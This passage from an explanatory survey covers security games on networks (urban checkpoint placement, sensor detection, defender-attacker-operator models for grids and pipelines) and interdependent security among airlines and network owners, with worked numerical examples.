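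The calculation can also be stopped early, once two limits on the defender's loss are close enough. The attacker's best reply gives the most she can lose with her current plan, and her own best reply gives the least she could lose with any plan. On a test network of 50 junctions, the gap between these limits fell to 1% of the highest target value after about 210 rounds, while the exact answer took 310.

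Both searches are NP-hard. For the defender, deciding whether K checkpoints can block all of the attacker's routes is the set-cover problem again, with routes as the items and roads as the groups. The attacker's search is hard because of the overlaps that misled RANGER. He wants a route whose roads tend to have checkpoints on the same days, since the checkpoints then block him on fewer days.

### The roads of Mumbai

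RUGGED solved games on maps of southern Mumbai, with attackers arriving from the sea, but its running time rose steeply. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe (2013) then introduced a faster version, SNARES, in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*. With four checkpoints, the two compare as follows.

| Junctions | RUGGED | SNARES |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 33 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 129 | 52 minutes | 21 seconds |
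| 252 | 9.5 hours | 31 seconds |

SNARES starts from better lists. When there is only one target, the best plan is to find the smallest set of roads that would cut it off and spread the checkpoints evenly over them at random. With two checkpoints and five such roads, each road gets a checkpoint 40% of the time. SNARES applies this rule to the most valuable target, and its starting lists are the resulting placements and the attacker's best replies to them.

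The program also tries a quick approximate search before turning to a slow exact one. In tests on random networks of 50 junctions, it needed the exact search in about 16% of rounds for the attacker and 2% for the defender. The answer is still optimal, because the program stops only after the exact searches also fail to find an improvement.

With these changes, SNARES could handle the whole city of 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets. With eight targets, it took 27 seconds to solve the game with one checkpoint, about two hours with five, 130 seconds with ten and 101 seconds with fifteen. The researchers had expected the middle cases to be hardest, as in other security games. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* notes that solvers of this kind can still take days or more when the inputs change often, and proposes simplifying the map before solving the game.

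The targets on the city map were arbitrary, which may have affected the running times as well as the plans. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) point out in *GUARD* that the real target values behind deployed security games remain inaccessible, so researchers often test on random ones. They found that random values tend to produce games in which the defender does well with very simple plans, even on realistic maps. Solvers may therefore perform better in such tests than they would on a police force's own target values.

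### Sensors that can miss an intruder

The Mumbai model assumes that a checkpoint always detects an attacker who passes it. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) uses sensors that can miss an attacker. Each link could have one of three kinds of sensor, with detection probabilities of about 0.30, 0.58 and 0.76. Better sensors cost more and raise more false alarms, and the defender has limits on both.

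If the intruder knows where the sensors are, he can easily find his best route. His chance of passing undetected is the product of his chances on the individual links, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each link gets a length of −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of detection there, so the best route is the shortest one. Suppose one route has a single sensor with a detection probability of 0.76, and another has two sensors with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.58. The routes' lengths are 1.43 and 1.22, so he should take the one with two sensors, where he passes undetected 29% of the time instead of 24%. One run of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds the best route to every target.

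This fails when the defender chooses the placement at random and the intruder knows only the odds. In an example from the study, the intruder has to pass two stages, each with an upper and a lower passage. The defender tosses a coin and puts perfect sensors on either both upper passages or both lower ones. An intruder who stays on one level gets through half the time, while one who switches levels is always detected. Each passage has a sensor half the time, so multiplying the odds link by link would give all four routes a one-in-four chance of success. No other lengths work either, because any that give both level routes some chance of success also give some chance to the routes that switch levels.

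Lin and colleagues prove that finding the intruder's best route against a randomized defence is NP-hard, even if he takes only one route. A shortcut can miss the best route if it finds his best route against each possible placement of the defences and then picks whichever of these does best on average. Suppose there are two equally likely placements. One route succeeds only against the first, another succeeds only against the second, and a third succeeds 80% of the time against either. The third is his best choice, but the shortcut never considers it because it isn't the best route against either placement. In tests, the shortcut found the true best route in only 53.8% of 3,000 comparisons. Adding eight more candidate routes per target, chosen as the shortest when lengths are averaged over the placements, raised this to 99.2% of 1,000 comparisons.

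Their method for the defender's randomized plans works like a double-oracle method with approximate searches. Its payoffs differed from the exact solution's by 0.43% of the possible range on average, and by 4.34% at worst. For fixed placements, the average shortfall was 3.64%, but in one case it was 48%. These comparisons all used networks of at most eight points. Larger networks had no exact solution to compare with, and the approximate searches have no guarantee.

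A defender who commits to fixed controls can still use the shortest-path method. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (Varshney and Wu, 2026) applies it to the design of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Engineers may build these networks from separate modules, and each boundary between modules gives the attacker another way in and the defender another place to monitor. For each design, the paper's program finds the attacker's best route, adjusts the spending on protection, and adds further routes to the calculation only when the attacker would switch to them. A boundary is worth having only if the gains in detection and containment outweigh the burden of coordinating the modules and the extra opportunities for attack.

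### An intruder who is already inside

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, consider a defender who knows that an intruder may be in the network but not where. She protects a few points of the attack graph and inspects them at random times. Between inspections, the intruder moves through the graph, choosing his next step at each point he reaches. He takes two steps on average between inspections, so his chance of completing at least n steps is (2/3)ⁿ, which is 44% for two steps and 13% for five. He therefore rarely gains from a long detour.

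One study compares intruders who know exactly which points the defender has protected, intruders who know nothing, and intruders with uncertain beliefs. On the attack graph of a warehouse robot, with 16 points and 24 links, the best protection was the same in all three cases, because most routes pass through a few bottlenecks. With five points protected this way, the intruder's chance of success was 2.5%, compared with 16.7% when the defender protected points along the shortest routes.

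The result was different for a demonstration web application with 33 points and 57 links, where several routes lead to the targets and no single point blocks them all. The best protection depended on what the intruder knew. With five points protected, the intruder succeeded 9% of the time under the best protection and 27.5% under the shortest-route rule, which mostly diverted him to a parallel route. The model assumes that a protected point always detects the intruder, so his real chances of success would be higher.

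The defender in this model doesn't randomize, because Kouam and Rass think that companies need clear instructions. In their own small example, though, randomizing would halve the intruder's best chance of success. He can reach the target through point B or point C with a success probability of 0.80, or by a longer route with 0.35. The defender can protect one point, and if he knows which, he succeeds with probability 0.80 whichever she chooses. If she instead tosses a coin between B and C and he knows only the odds, his chance is 0.40 through either point and 0.35 by the longer route.

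### Attacks that change the network

If an attacker strikes repeatedly, each success changes the next game. In the original example, with no tunnel or power line, suppose the attacker strikes once today and once tomorrow, and any site he destroys stays down. If he destroys either site today, the team can guard the other one all day tomorrow, and he gains nothing more. If today's attack fails, he expects to gain 2.86 tomorrow. Destroying the substation today is therefore worth only 4 − 2.86 = 1.14 more to him than failing, and destroying the terminal is worth 7.14 more. The best coverage of the terminal today rises from 5/7 to 25/29, about 0.86. The expected loss over both days is 3.84, compared with 5.71 if the defender could repair everything overnight.

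Such games, in which the players' actions move a system from one state to another, are called stochastic games. With many targets, they have so many states that a defender may try to learn a good plan from experience instead of computing one. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, from December 2025, examines how an attacker could exploit a defender who learns this way. Its network has three linked assets, each either compromised or not, which makes eight states. At each stage, the attacker and the defender each choose one asset or do nothing. The probability that an attack succeeds is between 0.4 and 0.7 for an undefended asset, depending on the support it gets from the others, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for a defended one.

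The defender uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each state. The defender chooses actions with higher estimates more often, using the same formula as quantal response. The attacker knows the method and sees the same events, so he can calculate the defender's current estimates and the probability of each action. He can also plan his attacks to influence what the defender learns.

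Over 50 trials of 2,000 episodes each, this attacker did better than one who was also learning by trial and error. He also outperformed an attacker who had the same knowledge but used it only to maximize immediate gain, so planning ahead contributed to his advantage. When the defender chose more randomly, the informed attacker's lead over the learning one shrank, but his total gains rose because the defender guarded the wrong asset more often. A Stackelberg plan leaves no learning process to manipulate, but the defender must know the payoffs in advance to compute it.

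## Networks that can reroute after an attack

Most of the models so far need a number for the loss from an attack on each target. Some networks have no such numbers because their operators can reroute supply when a part fails. Suppose three power lines feed a city that needs 100 units of electricity, and each line can carry 60. The city has enough power if any one line fails, but it is 40 units short if two fail.

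| Lines lost | Capacity left | Demand unserved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 0 |
| 1 | 120 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |

Losing one line does no harm, so a table of target values would have to give every line a value of 0. The predicted loss from two lines would then also be 0, when the actual loss is 40. Giving each line a value of 20 would be right for two lines, but the predicted loss would be 20 instead of 0 for one line and 60 instead of 100 for all three. Effective values allow for damage that spreads, but they have the same problem because they also give each target one number and add the numbers up.

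A table with an entry for every combination of lost lines would work, but 50 lines have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Each entry also depends on how well the operator reroutes. A group at the Naval Postgraduate School therefore uses a model of how the network runs to calculate entries only as needed. *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2015) defines resilience by what an operator can still do after components fail.

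### Defend, attack, operate

*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) describes a three-stage game called a defender-attacker-defender model. The defender first makes some components invulnerable by hardening them. The attacker sees which ones and destroys a limited number of the others. The operator then runs what is left at the lowest possible cost, including a penalty for unserved demand. The operator may be a different organisation from the defender, but the model assumes both have the same goal.

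For the three lines, let w_k be 1 if the defender hardens line k, x_k be 1 if the attacker strikes it, and y_k be the power it carries. The problem is

min over w, max over x, min over y of 100 − (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

where each y_k lies between 0 and 60 × (1 − x_k(1 − w_k)), and the total cannot exceed 100. A line's capacity falls to zero only if the attacker strikes it and the defender has not hardened it.

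The solution starts with the last stage. With n lines working, the operator leaves 100 − 60n units unserved, or none if n is at least two. The attacker therefore destroys as many lines as he can, and the defender compares the outcomes for each number of hardened lines.

| Lines hardened | Unserved after one attack | After two attacks | After three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
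| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an attacker can strike two of three lines, hardening one line doesn't reduce the loss, because the attacker strikes the other two. Hardening a second line eliminates the loss, because the attacker can then disable only one line and the network can reroute around it. The value of hardening a line therefore depends on how many others are already hardened.

The defender could also build a fourth line, an option that *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) adds to the model. Two attacks would then leave two lines working, so one new line would do as much as hardening two old ones. Three attacks would still leave 40 units unserved.

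The defender's best choice depends on how many attacks she expects. She has to guess that number, so Brown and colleagues advise solving the model for a range of values. They also assume that the attacker knows the network perfectly, which they defend as prudent because a less informed attacker can't do more damage. But the defender may then spend her budget guarding against an attack that nobody can plan.

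### Solving larger networks

The last two stages are awkward to solve together because the attacker maximises the cost and the operator minimises it. If the operator's problem is a linear program, it has a dual, which is a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Replacing the operator's problem with its dual turns both stages into a single maximisation, which standard software can handle.

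This works best if the model keeps an attacked line but sets the penalty for using it so high that the operator avoids it. In the example, if the penalty is 1 for each unserved unit and 2 for each unit sent over a destroyed line, the operator will never use a destroyed line.

To include the first stage, Alderson and colleagues alternate between two programs. The first finds the worst attack on the current hardening plan. The loss from that attack is an upper limit on the worst-case loss under the best possible plan. The second finds the best plan against the attacks found so far, with the operator responding separately to each. Because it ignores all other attacks, it gives a lower limit on the same loss. The method stops when the two limits are close enough.

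The table follows the method for the three lines when the defender can harden one and the attacker can strike two.

| Round | Line hardened | Worst attack on this plan | Loss | Lower limit from attacks found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Lines 1 and 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | Line 1 | Lines 2 and 3 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | Line 2 | Lines 1 and 3 | 40 | 40 |

After the third round, one of the three attacks avoids whichever line the defender hardens. The upper and lower limits are now both 40, which proves that hardening a single line can't help. Here the method had to find every possible pair of lines before stopping, but in larger problems it usually stops much earlier.

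*Implementing Defender-Attacker-Operator (DAO) Optimization* (Brown and Craparo, 2023) extends the method to operators who face yes-or-no decisions, where the dual is no longer a valid substitute for the operator's problem. Brown and Craparo tested it on an American transport network with 1,229 points and 2,077 links, lent to them by military planners. With six links or sites to defend and 14 attacks, they count about 10⁴⁸ combinations. They found plans within 10% of the best possible in a few minutes on a portable workstation.

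### Power grids and fuel supply

Grid operators routinely check that they could still meet all demand after any single failure. The three-line network passes this check, although two attacks would black out part of the city.

Brown and colleagues studied coordinated attacks on a standard test grid with 48 connection points and 69 lines. The attacker could cut four lines and the defender could harden eight. Unserved demand cost $1,000 per megawatt-hour.

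| Hardening plan | Cost per hour after the worst attack |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| The four lines in the worst attack on the unhardened grid, plus the best four others | $538,192 |
| Best plan | $421,028 |

A sensible planner might choose the middle plan, but it costs almost 28% more than the best one. The best plan protects only two of the four lines from the original worst attack. The other two remain exposed, but the attacker's best reply is to strike elsewhere.

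The grid is hypothetical, but the power flow calculation is an approximation that the industry uses for security checks. Alderson and colleagues regard this as a major strength. They criticise studies that judge a grid's vulnerability only from its pattern of connections and never check the results against an industry model.

In 2006 the group could not yet solve the three-stage problem for a full-sized grid. By 2011, according to Alderson and colleagues, other work from the school had solved some large, realistic cases.

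Brown and colleagues also examined the Louisiana part of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency stock of crude oil, where two storage sites supply refineries, ports and export pipelines. The researchers chose three defence plans by hand and calculated the worst attack on each. With no defence, destroying the two storage sites stops all the oil. If the defender protects a backbone of key components, the attacker must destroy at least seven others to cut the output below half. Protecting everything within ten miles of each storage site preserves three-quarters of the output, however many attacks occur. The pipeline data were estimates from public sources, which the researchers argue would also be good enough for a terrorist.

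### Why a ranked list can mislead

Agencies often rank components by importance and protect as many as they can afford, starting from the top. Suppose oil must pass through two stages of pipes. The pipes in the first stage have capacities of 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and those in the second have 9, 9, 4, 4 and 4, so each stage can carry 30.

The worst single attack destroys the pipe with capacity 10 and leaves a flow of 20. The worst pair of attacks destroys the two pipes with capacity 9 and leaves 12. Destroying the 10 and one of the 9s would still leave 20. The most important pipe is not part of the most important pair, so no single ranking of the pipes gives the worst attack for both one pipe and two.

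Alderson and colleagues found the same pattern in an imaginary defence of the seven bridges of Königsberg. They invented plausible traffic for 7,600 travellers, whose journeys average 37.6 minutes when every bridge is open. In their model, the attacker destroys two bridges and the travellers find new routes.

| Bridges hardened | Best choice | Average journey after the worst attack (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
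| 0 | None | 82.1 |
| 1 | c | 75.9 |
| 2 | b, d | 65.3 |
| 3 | b, c, d | 58.9 |
| 4 | b, c, f, g | 55.0 |

Bridge c is the best single bridge to harden and belongs to the best set of three, but not to the best pair. Traffic is also a poor guide to which bridges to harden, since losing the busiest bridge causes only the third-longest delay. Planning for random failures would not have been enough either, because losing two bridges at random adds 18.9 minutes on average, compared with 44.5 for the worst pair. Building a new, invulnerable bridge between the two banks and hardening one old bridge would reduce the average journey to 53.5 minutes, which is better than hardening four old bridges.

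The model assumes that travellers spread themselves over the routes to minimise total travel time. Real drivers who each look for their own fastest route could take longer, so the model may underestimate delays.

Brown and Craparo tested a simple rule on their transport network, protecting the six components where an attack would cause the most delay. The rule led to less delay than the full method's plan in the two smallest of five test cases. In the largest case, delay was 19% higher than with no attack under the rule, and 13% higher under the full method. This comparison favours the rule, because the attacker in its test also followed a simple rule instead of looking for the worst attack. Brown and Craparo note that without the full method's lower bound, a planner couldn't tell when to trust the simple rule.

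### Have operators used these models?

Most of the documented use is in teaching and military planning. Teams of officers studying at the Naval Postgraduate School collect public data on a real system and look for the worst attack on it. Alderson and colleagues count more than 150 such exercises by 2011. Brown and colleagues report that related models had been built into two military planning tools, one for placing missile defences and the other for delaying a nuclear weapons project.

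Researchers have worked less closely with civilian operators. Brown and colleagues presented their findings to many companies and describe the response as enthusiastic. *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience* (Alderson, 2018) reports taking the approach to a workshop for disaster planners in the US Virgin Islands. None of these accounts names a utility or pipeline company that changed its defences because of such a study. This is weak evidence that none did, since companies have good reason to keep their weak points and repairs secret.

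Cost may also hold operators back. Brown and colleagues note that owners built most infrastructure to be cheap to run and have little financial incentive to prepare for attacks. They suggest subsidies, tax changes and new regulation, or investments with a second use, such as spare transmission capacity that also allows more trade in electricity.

### Fixed hardening and random patrols

Patrols can change every day, but a hardened line stays hardened for years, and anyone can find out which lines are hardened. The three-stage models therefore compute a single fixed plan, while the airport and port systems compute probabilities for possible patrol schedules.

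Suppose the defender of the three power lines has one guard team instead of the money to harden one line, and she sends it to a line chosen at random each night. The attacker strikes two lines at once without knowing where the team is. There is a two-thirds chance that the team saves one of those lines and the city loses no power. Otherwise, 40 units go unserved, so the expected loss is 13.3 units, compared with 40 if she hardens one line. A defender who can't tolerate even one blackout would still do better to harden two lines.

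Brown and colleagues found the same effect when they modelled the border near Yuma, Arizona, where an infiltrator chooses among known routes. Without extra security, the chance of detecting him was 4%. Two checkpoints, sensors, road patrols and a helicopter, all visible to him, raised it only to 11%. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%. The researchers trust the comparison more than the percentages. They expect infiltrators to learn about the hidden measures eventually, and suggest that a game with randomised strategies may then be necessary.

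A model can easily combine random protection with rerouting if the attacker can disable only one facility. The loss from disabling a bridge is then the extra travel cost after drivers reroute, so a single number per bridge is enough again. Suppose that loss is 10 and an attack costs the attacker 4. If the defender protects the bridge with probability 0.6, the attacker expects to gain 0.4 × 10 = 4, which only just covers his cost, so he has no reason to attack.

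A defender who commits first should pay for this deterrence if full-time protection costs less than 16.7, because 60% of 16.7 is 10, the loss she avoids. If both sides move at the same time, she can't deter the attacker this way, and protection is worth buying only below a price of 10. With several bridges, she has to deter attacks on every bridge worth attacking, or the attacker will choose one that she hasn't protected enough.

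### Several attacks and weakest links

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) proved in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* that computing the defender's best committed plan is NP-hard when attackers can strike several targets at once, even if the total loss is just the sum of the losses at each target. A Nash equilibrium for players who move at the same time can still be computed quickly. Wang and Shroff also allow for total losses that differ from this sum.

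Clavijo Mesa, Wu and Zio (2025), in *Game theory-based defense strategies against coordinated attacks on multi-state interdependent critical infrastructures*, calculate a separate payoff for each combination of failed targets. Their example links a power grid to a water network. Every power source needs cooling water from two points, and every water source needs electricity from two, so disruption spreads between the networks only if both feeds are impaired. Ten targets have 1,024 combinations, so they limit the game to nodes that rank high on three measures of position in the network. They argue that attackers would probably choose targets this way because maps are easier to get than operating data. An attacker with better information could look for a damaging combination that the ranking misses, such as the two pipes with capacity 9.

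Some systems fail as soon as any one part does. In a classic Colonel Blotto game, the player who commits more resources to a contest wins it, and each player's score is the total value of the contests they win. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a March 2026 review of these games, also covers versions in which the result is all or nothing.

Suppose a pipeline has three pumping stations in a row, the defender places two guard teams at random, and the attacker strikes one station. That station is unguarded a third of the time. If each station counts separately, the defender keeps 89% of them on average. But the oil stops if any station fails, so the pipeline keeps running only 67% of the time. If the stations were on three parallel pipelines, each able to carry all the oil, one attack would never stop the supply.

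Cutting costs tends to move a system towards the weakest-link case. Brown and colleagues point out that a company that removes every spare route from its supply chain is left with a tree-shaped network, in which breaking any link cuts someone off. Adding a few alternative routes, or moving spare capacity to a better place, can fix this cheaply.

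## Owners whose precautions affect one another

A company that owns all three pumping stations on a pipeline can weigh the cost of guarding each against the loss of the whole line. If each station has a different owner, each pays for its own guards, and how much they protect it depends on whether the others guard their stations. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this problem as a game with no attacker, in which losses occur at random. Its main example is airline baggage.

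### One airline's bag on another's plane

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. According to Kunreuther and Heal, the bag containing it was checked in at Malta and went through Frankfurt and Heathrow, where nobody inspected it. Pan Am could not have saved the plane by screening only the bags its own passengers checked in. When Kunreuther and Heal wrote, El Al was the only airline that screened bags transferred from other airlines.

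Their basic model has two identical airlines. On each trip, an airline that doesn't screen has a probability p of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a probability q of passing one to the other airline, where it explodes. Losing a plane costs L. Screening costs c per trip and catches every bomb checked in with that airline, but none in the bags it receives from the other. One airline's expected cost is then:

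| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **This airline screens** | c | c + qL |
| **This airline doesn't** | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

The factor (1 − p) in the last cell is there because a plane can blow up only once.

If the other airline screens, screening is cheaper when c is below pL. If it doesn't, screening is cheaper when c + qL is below pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c below p(1 − q)L. The second limit is lower because, with probability q, a bag from the other airline destroys the plane even if the airline has screened its own bags.

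With p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185, the two limits are 200 and 180, so each airline screens if the other does and not otherwise. If both screen, each pays 185, and dropping the screening would raise an airline's expected cost to 200. If neither screens, each has an expected cost of 280, and screening alone would raise that to 285. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, but each airline's expected cost is 95 higher when neither screens.

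When screening costs 250, both airlines would still be better off if both screened, since 250 is less than 280. But each would rather not screen whatever the other does, so neither screens. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and one airline's promise to screen would not persuade the other to do so.

How rare bombs are determines which of the two problems the airlines face. Kunreuther and Heal write that both equilibria exist for a wide range of costs and risks, but the gap between the lowest and highest costs at which both exist is only a fraction q of pL. If p and q are both one in a million and a lost plane costs $1 billion, the upper limit is $1,000 and the lower limit is a tenth of a cent less. Between $1,000 and about $2,000 a trip, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma. With bombs this rare, the airlines would almost never be in a situation where a little reassurance about each other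 was enough.

### How many owners it takes to tip the rest

The gap can be much wider when one careless owner endangers everyone. A bag explodes on only one plane, so adding airlines divides the same danger among more of them, whereas a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. Fire falls between the two. Heal's insurance agent told him that a serious fire in his apartment building would normally damage two floors above and two below.

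The table gives the highest cost at which an owner takes precautions when nobody else does, still with p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000. It assumes that each floor has one apartment and that the owner's apartment has two floors above it and two below where the building is tall enough.

| Owners | Airlines | Apartments | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 10 | 181 | 131 | 77 |
| 50 | 181 | 131 | 1 |

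If everyone else takes precautions, the limit is 200 in every case. So on a network of 50 computers, almost any cost of protection below 200 allows two stable outcomes, one in which everybody protects their machine and one in which nobody does.

A group can tip from the bad outcome to the good one, because once enough owners take precautions, the rest find it worthwhile to join them. With ten airlines and a screening cost of 185, an airline will pay just under 185 at most if seven others do not screen, and up to 187 if six do not. If three airlines start to screen, each of the remaining seven faces only six others that do not, so they all follow. With ten computers at the same cost, nine owners have to act before the tenth will, because a single unprotected neighbour lowers the most an owner will pay to 180.

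Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, proved that the smallest group able to tip the others is also the cheapest, so anyone who wants to change the outcome need only look for the smallest such group.

Some shared risks behave differently. The more people take a vaccine, the less the rest need it, so the stable result is usually that some people take it and others don't.

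### Insurance, liability, subsidies and rules

Ordinary insurance doesn't solve the airlines' problem. Suppose each airline has its own insurer, which charges the expected loss. If neither airline screens, each premium is 280. An airline that starts screening alone still has an expected loss of 100 from its partner's bags, so its insurer can cut the premium by only 180, less than the 185 that screening costs. A single insurer covering both airlines could require both to screen, give each a discount of 200 and still gain, because its expected claims would fall by 280 per airline. Either kind of insurer has to inspect the airlines or leave part of the loss uninsured, since a fully insured airline has less reason to be careful.

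Making each airline pay for the damage its bags do elsewhere would raise the limit from pL to (p + q)L, or 300, when the other airline screens. That would also end the prisoner's dilemma at 250. But it can be hard to prove which airline's bag caused the damage. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed many months of forensic work to establish which bag destroyed flight 103 and where it came from. They also cite a New York ruling under which someone who negligently sets fire to a building is liable to its owner, but not to the neighbours if the fire spreads.

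A fine or subsidy only has to cover the gap between the cost of a precaution and what an owner would pay for it unprompted. With two airlines and a screening cost of 185, slightly more than 5 is enough. A subsidy has to be paid, but a fine large enough to work is never collected. One airline could pay the subsidy itself. If it gave its partner 6, the partner would screen, and the first airline's total cost, including the subsidy and its own screening, would fall from 280 to 191. At a screening cost of 250, making an airline screen whatever its partner does takes a fine or subsidy of slightly more than 70, which has to stay in place because without it either airline would save 50 by stopping.

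A rule requiring both airlines to screen works in either case, and at a cost of 185 neither airline would have reason to break it once it trusted the other to comply. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that private inspectors could help to enforce such rules. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, could also enforce screening without a government by telling members to refuse bags from airlines that don't screen. It already applied a similar policy to tickets. Refusing the bags would remove the danger from other airlines, so each airline's decision would depend only on its own p.

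### A deliberate attacker

The probabilities p and q stay the same whatever the airlines do, which fits fires better than bombings. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) adds an attacker who chooses at most one site and tries to maximize total damage minus the cost of the attack. The probability of an attack is then an output of the model, so nobody has to estimate it from the few attacks on record.

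The equilibrium has to be in mixed strategies, because no outcome in which every player makes a definite choice is stable. If every owner takes precautions, the attacker does not attack, and each owner can then save money by stopping. Once they stop, he attacks, and whichever owner he picks would rather have been protected.

Suppose airline A passes bags to airline B, but B passes none to A. If an airline does not screen bags, a bomb checked in with it destroys that airline's plane with probability 0.6. If A does not screen, a bomb checked in with A destroys B's plane with probability 0.3. Each plane is worth 1,000, screening costs 240 and an attack costs the attacker 180.

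An airline screens if the chance that the attacker picks it, times 600, is more than 240. It is indifferent when that chance is 0.4, so in equilibrium he attacks each airline with probability 0.4 and neither with probability 0.2. He must also be indifferent, so the expected damage from attacking either airline must equal his cost of 180. An attack on an unscreened A does expected damage of 900, so A screens with probability 0.8 (0.2 × 900 = 180). An attack on an unscreened B does 600, so B screens with probability 0.7 (0.3 × 600 = 180).

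A therefore screens more than B, even though A does not care about B's plane. A attracts the attacker because its failure would also cause damage elsewhere, so it screens to protect itself. Chan and colleagues describe this as an implicit form of cooperation.

Despite this cooperation, screening and losses total 504 in this equilibrium, well above what the two airlines could achieve together. If a single defender ran both and publicly committed to screening very slightly more often than in this equilibrium, no attack would be worth making and the total would be a little over 360. The difference arises because the attacker in this game moves at the same time as the owners, as Lou and colleagues note. The next section covers owners who commit first, guard many targets each and randomize among them.

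Chan and colleagues found a fast algorithm for computing every equilibrium when an owner's precautions do nothing against risk transferred from other sites, as in the baggage example. The algorithm sorts the sites by how much an attacker stands to gain from each, and the attacker considers only those at the top of the list. If no owner takes precautions until the chance of a direct attack reaches 5%, the attacker chooses among at most about 20 sites, however large the network, and the owners of all the others spend nothing on precautions.

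If precautions also block some of the risk arriving from other owners, finding an equilibrium becomes much harder. In *Computing Nash Equilibrium in Interdependent Defense Games*, Chan and Ortiz (2015) showed that there is probably no efficient method for the general case. They did find an efficient method for risk that spreads through a tree from a single source, and it comes as close to an equilibrium as the user wants.

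### A game with 27,106 networks

*Interdependent Defense Games* tested the harder case on a 2010 map of the internet with 27,106 separately run networks and 100,402 links. Precautions blocked at least 95% of transferred attacks. Each player started with random probabilities for its choices and repeatedly adjusted them in whichever direction improved its own result, until no player could gain more than a small tolerance by changing. Each round took one or two seconds, but at the smallest tolerance, some runs had not reached that point after 2,000 rounds.

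In one version, every network would lose 600 million from a successful attack and could protect itself for 600,000, but none did. The attacker gave about 1,000 networks a fairly high and nearly equal chance of attack. Most of these were at the edge of the map, with few or no outward links.

The inputs largely explain this apparent collective failure. At these prices, protection pays for a network with no outward links only if the attacker has at least a 1 in 900 chance of picking it, and he was choosing among more than 900 networks. Society would not gain from universal protection either, since protecting everybody would cost about 16 billion and one attack does expected damage of 540 million. The inputs also make every unprotected network equally attractive to him, so the result is of little use for predicting which real networks an attacker would prefer.

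When Chan and colleagues drew the losses and costs at random, the outcome depended on how precisely they solved the game. With a loose tolerance, owners protected themselves either nearly always or almost never. With a tighter one, more owners protected themselves about half the time, and the attacker spread his choices over more networks, including better connected ones. Because the pattern changed as the solution became more accurate, it is a poor guide to the exact equilibrium. Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2017), in *Interdependent defense games with applications to internet security*, report a newer method that is more efficient on the same kind of game and gets closer to equilibrium.

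### Several owners on one attack graph

In the baggage model, trouble can pass from one owner to another only once, but an intruder in a computer network may cross several owners' machines to reach his target. *Selfish or Malicious* (Abdallah, Woods and Cason, 2026) places several defenders on an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder could take. Each defender protects some of the assets and can spend money to make steps less likely to succeed. Some players may be malicious insiders, who use their position to maximize the total loss.

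The comparison with ordinary selfish owners follows *When Selfish Meets Evil*, which introduced the "price of malice", the efficiency a system loses when some of its players are malicious. Abdallah and colleagues proved that their game has an equilibrium and that the inefficiency grows exponentially with the security budget. They also tested the model on four real-world systems and compared it with four common ways of dividing a security budget.

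Exponential growth need not be as alarming as it sounds. Suppose an intruder must get past two owners in turn to cause a loss of 100, and each unit that either owner spends halves the intruder's chance of success. If the second owner is malicious and spends nothing, the expected losses are as follows.

| Budget of each owner | Both spend it | One spends nothing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 2 |
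| 5 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,024 |

The ratio grows rapidly because the loss with two honest owners shrinks so fast. The insider does the most damage in absolute terms when budgets are small.

### People who misjudge small probabilities

Abdallah and colleagues also allow for owners who misjudge risk. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, and economists describe this with a weighting function that turns the true probability into the one a person acts on. A common version, due to the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec, replaces a probability p with

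w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^a)

where a is 1 for someone who judges correctly and lower for someone who doesn't. With a = 0.65, a true 1% feels like about 7%, and a true 90% like about 79%.

This bias widens the gap between the two airlines' limits because it makes them overvalue removing a risk completely and undervalue reducing it. If the partner screens, screening cuts the risk of losing the plane from 0.2 to zero, which feels like a cut from 0.256 to zero. If the partner doesn't, screening cuts the risk from 0.28 to 0.1, which feels like a cut from 0.310 to 0.179. The limit rises from 200 to 256 in the first case and falls from 180 to 131 in the second.

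This bias can help or harm. At a cost of 250, accurate airlines are stuck in the prisoner's dilemma, but biased ones can sustain screening by both. At 150, accurate airlines would screen whatever the other did, but biased ones may both refuse to go first. In the example with one-in-a-million risks, the limits become about $4 million and $800,000, so tipping would matter a great deal after all. However, those limits come from applying a formula far outside the laboratory choices it was fitted to, and an airline with its own risk analysts should not be willing to pay $4 million to remove a risk worth $1,000.

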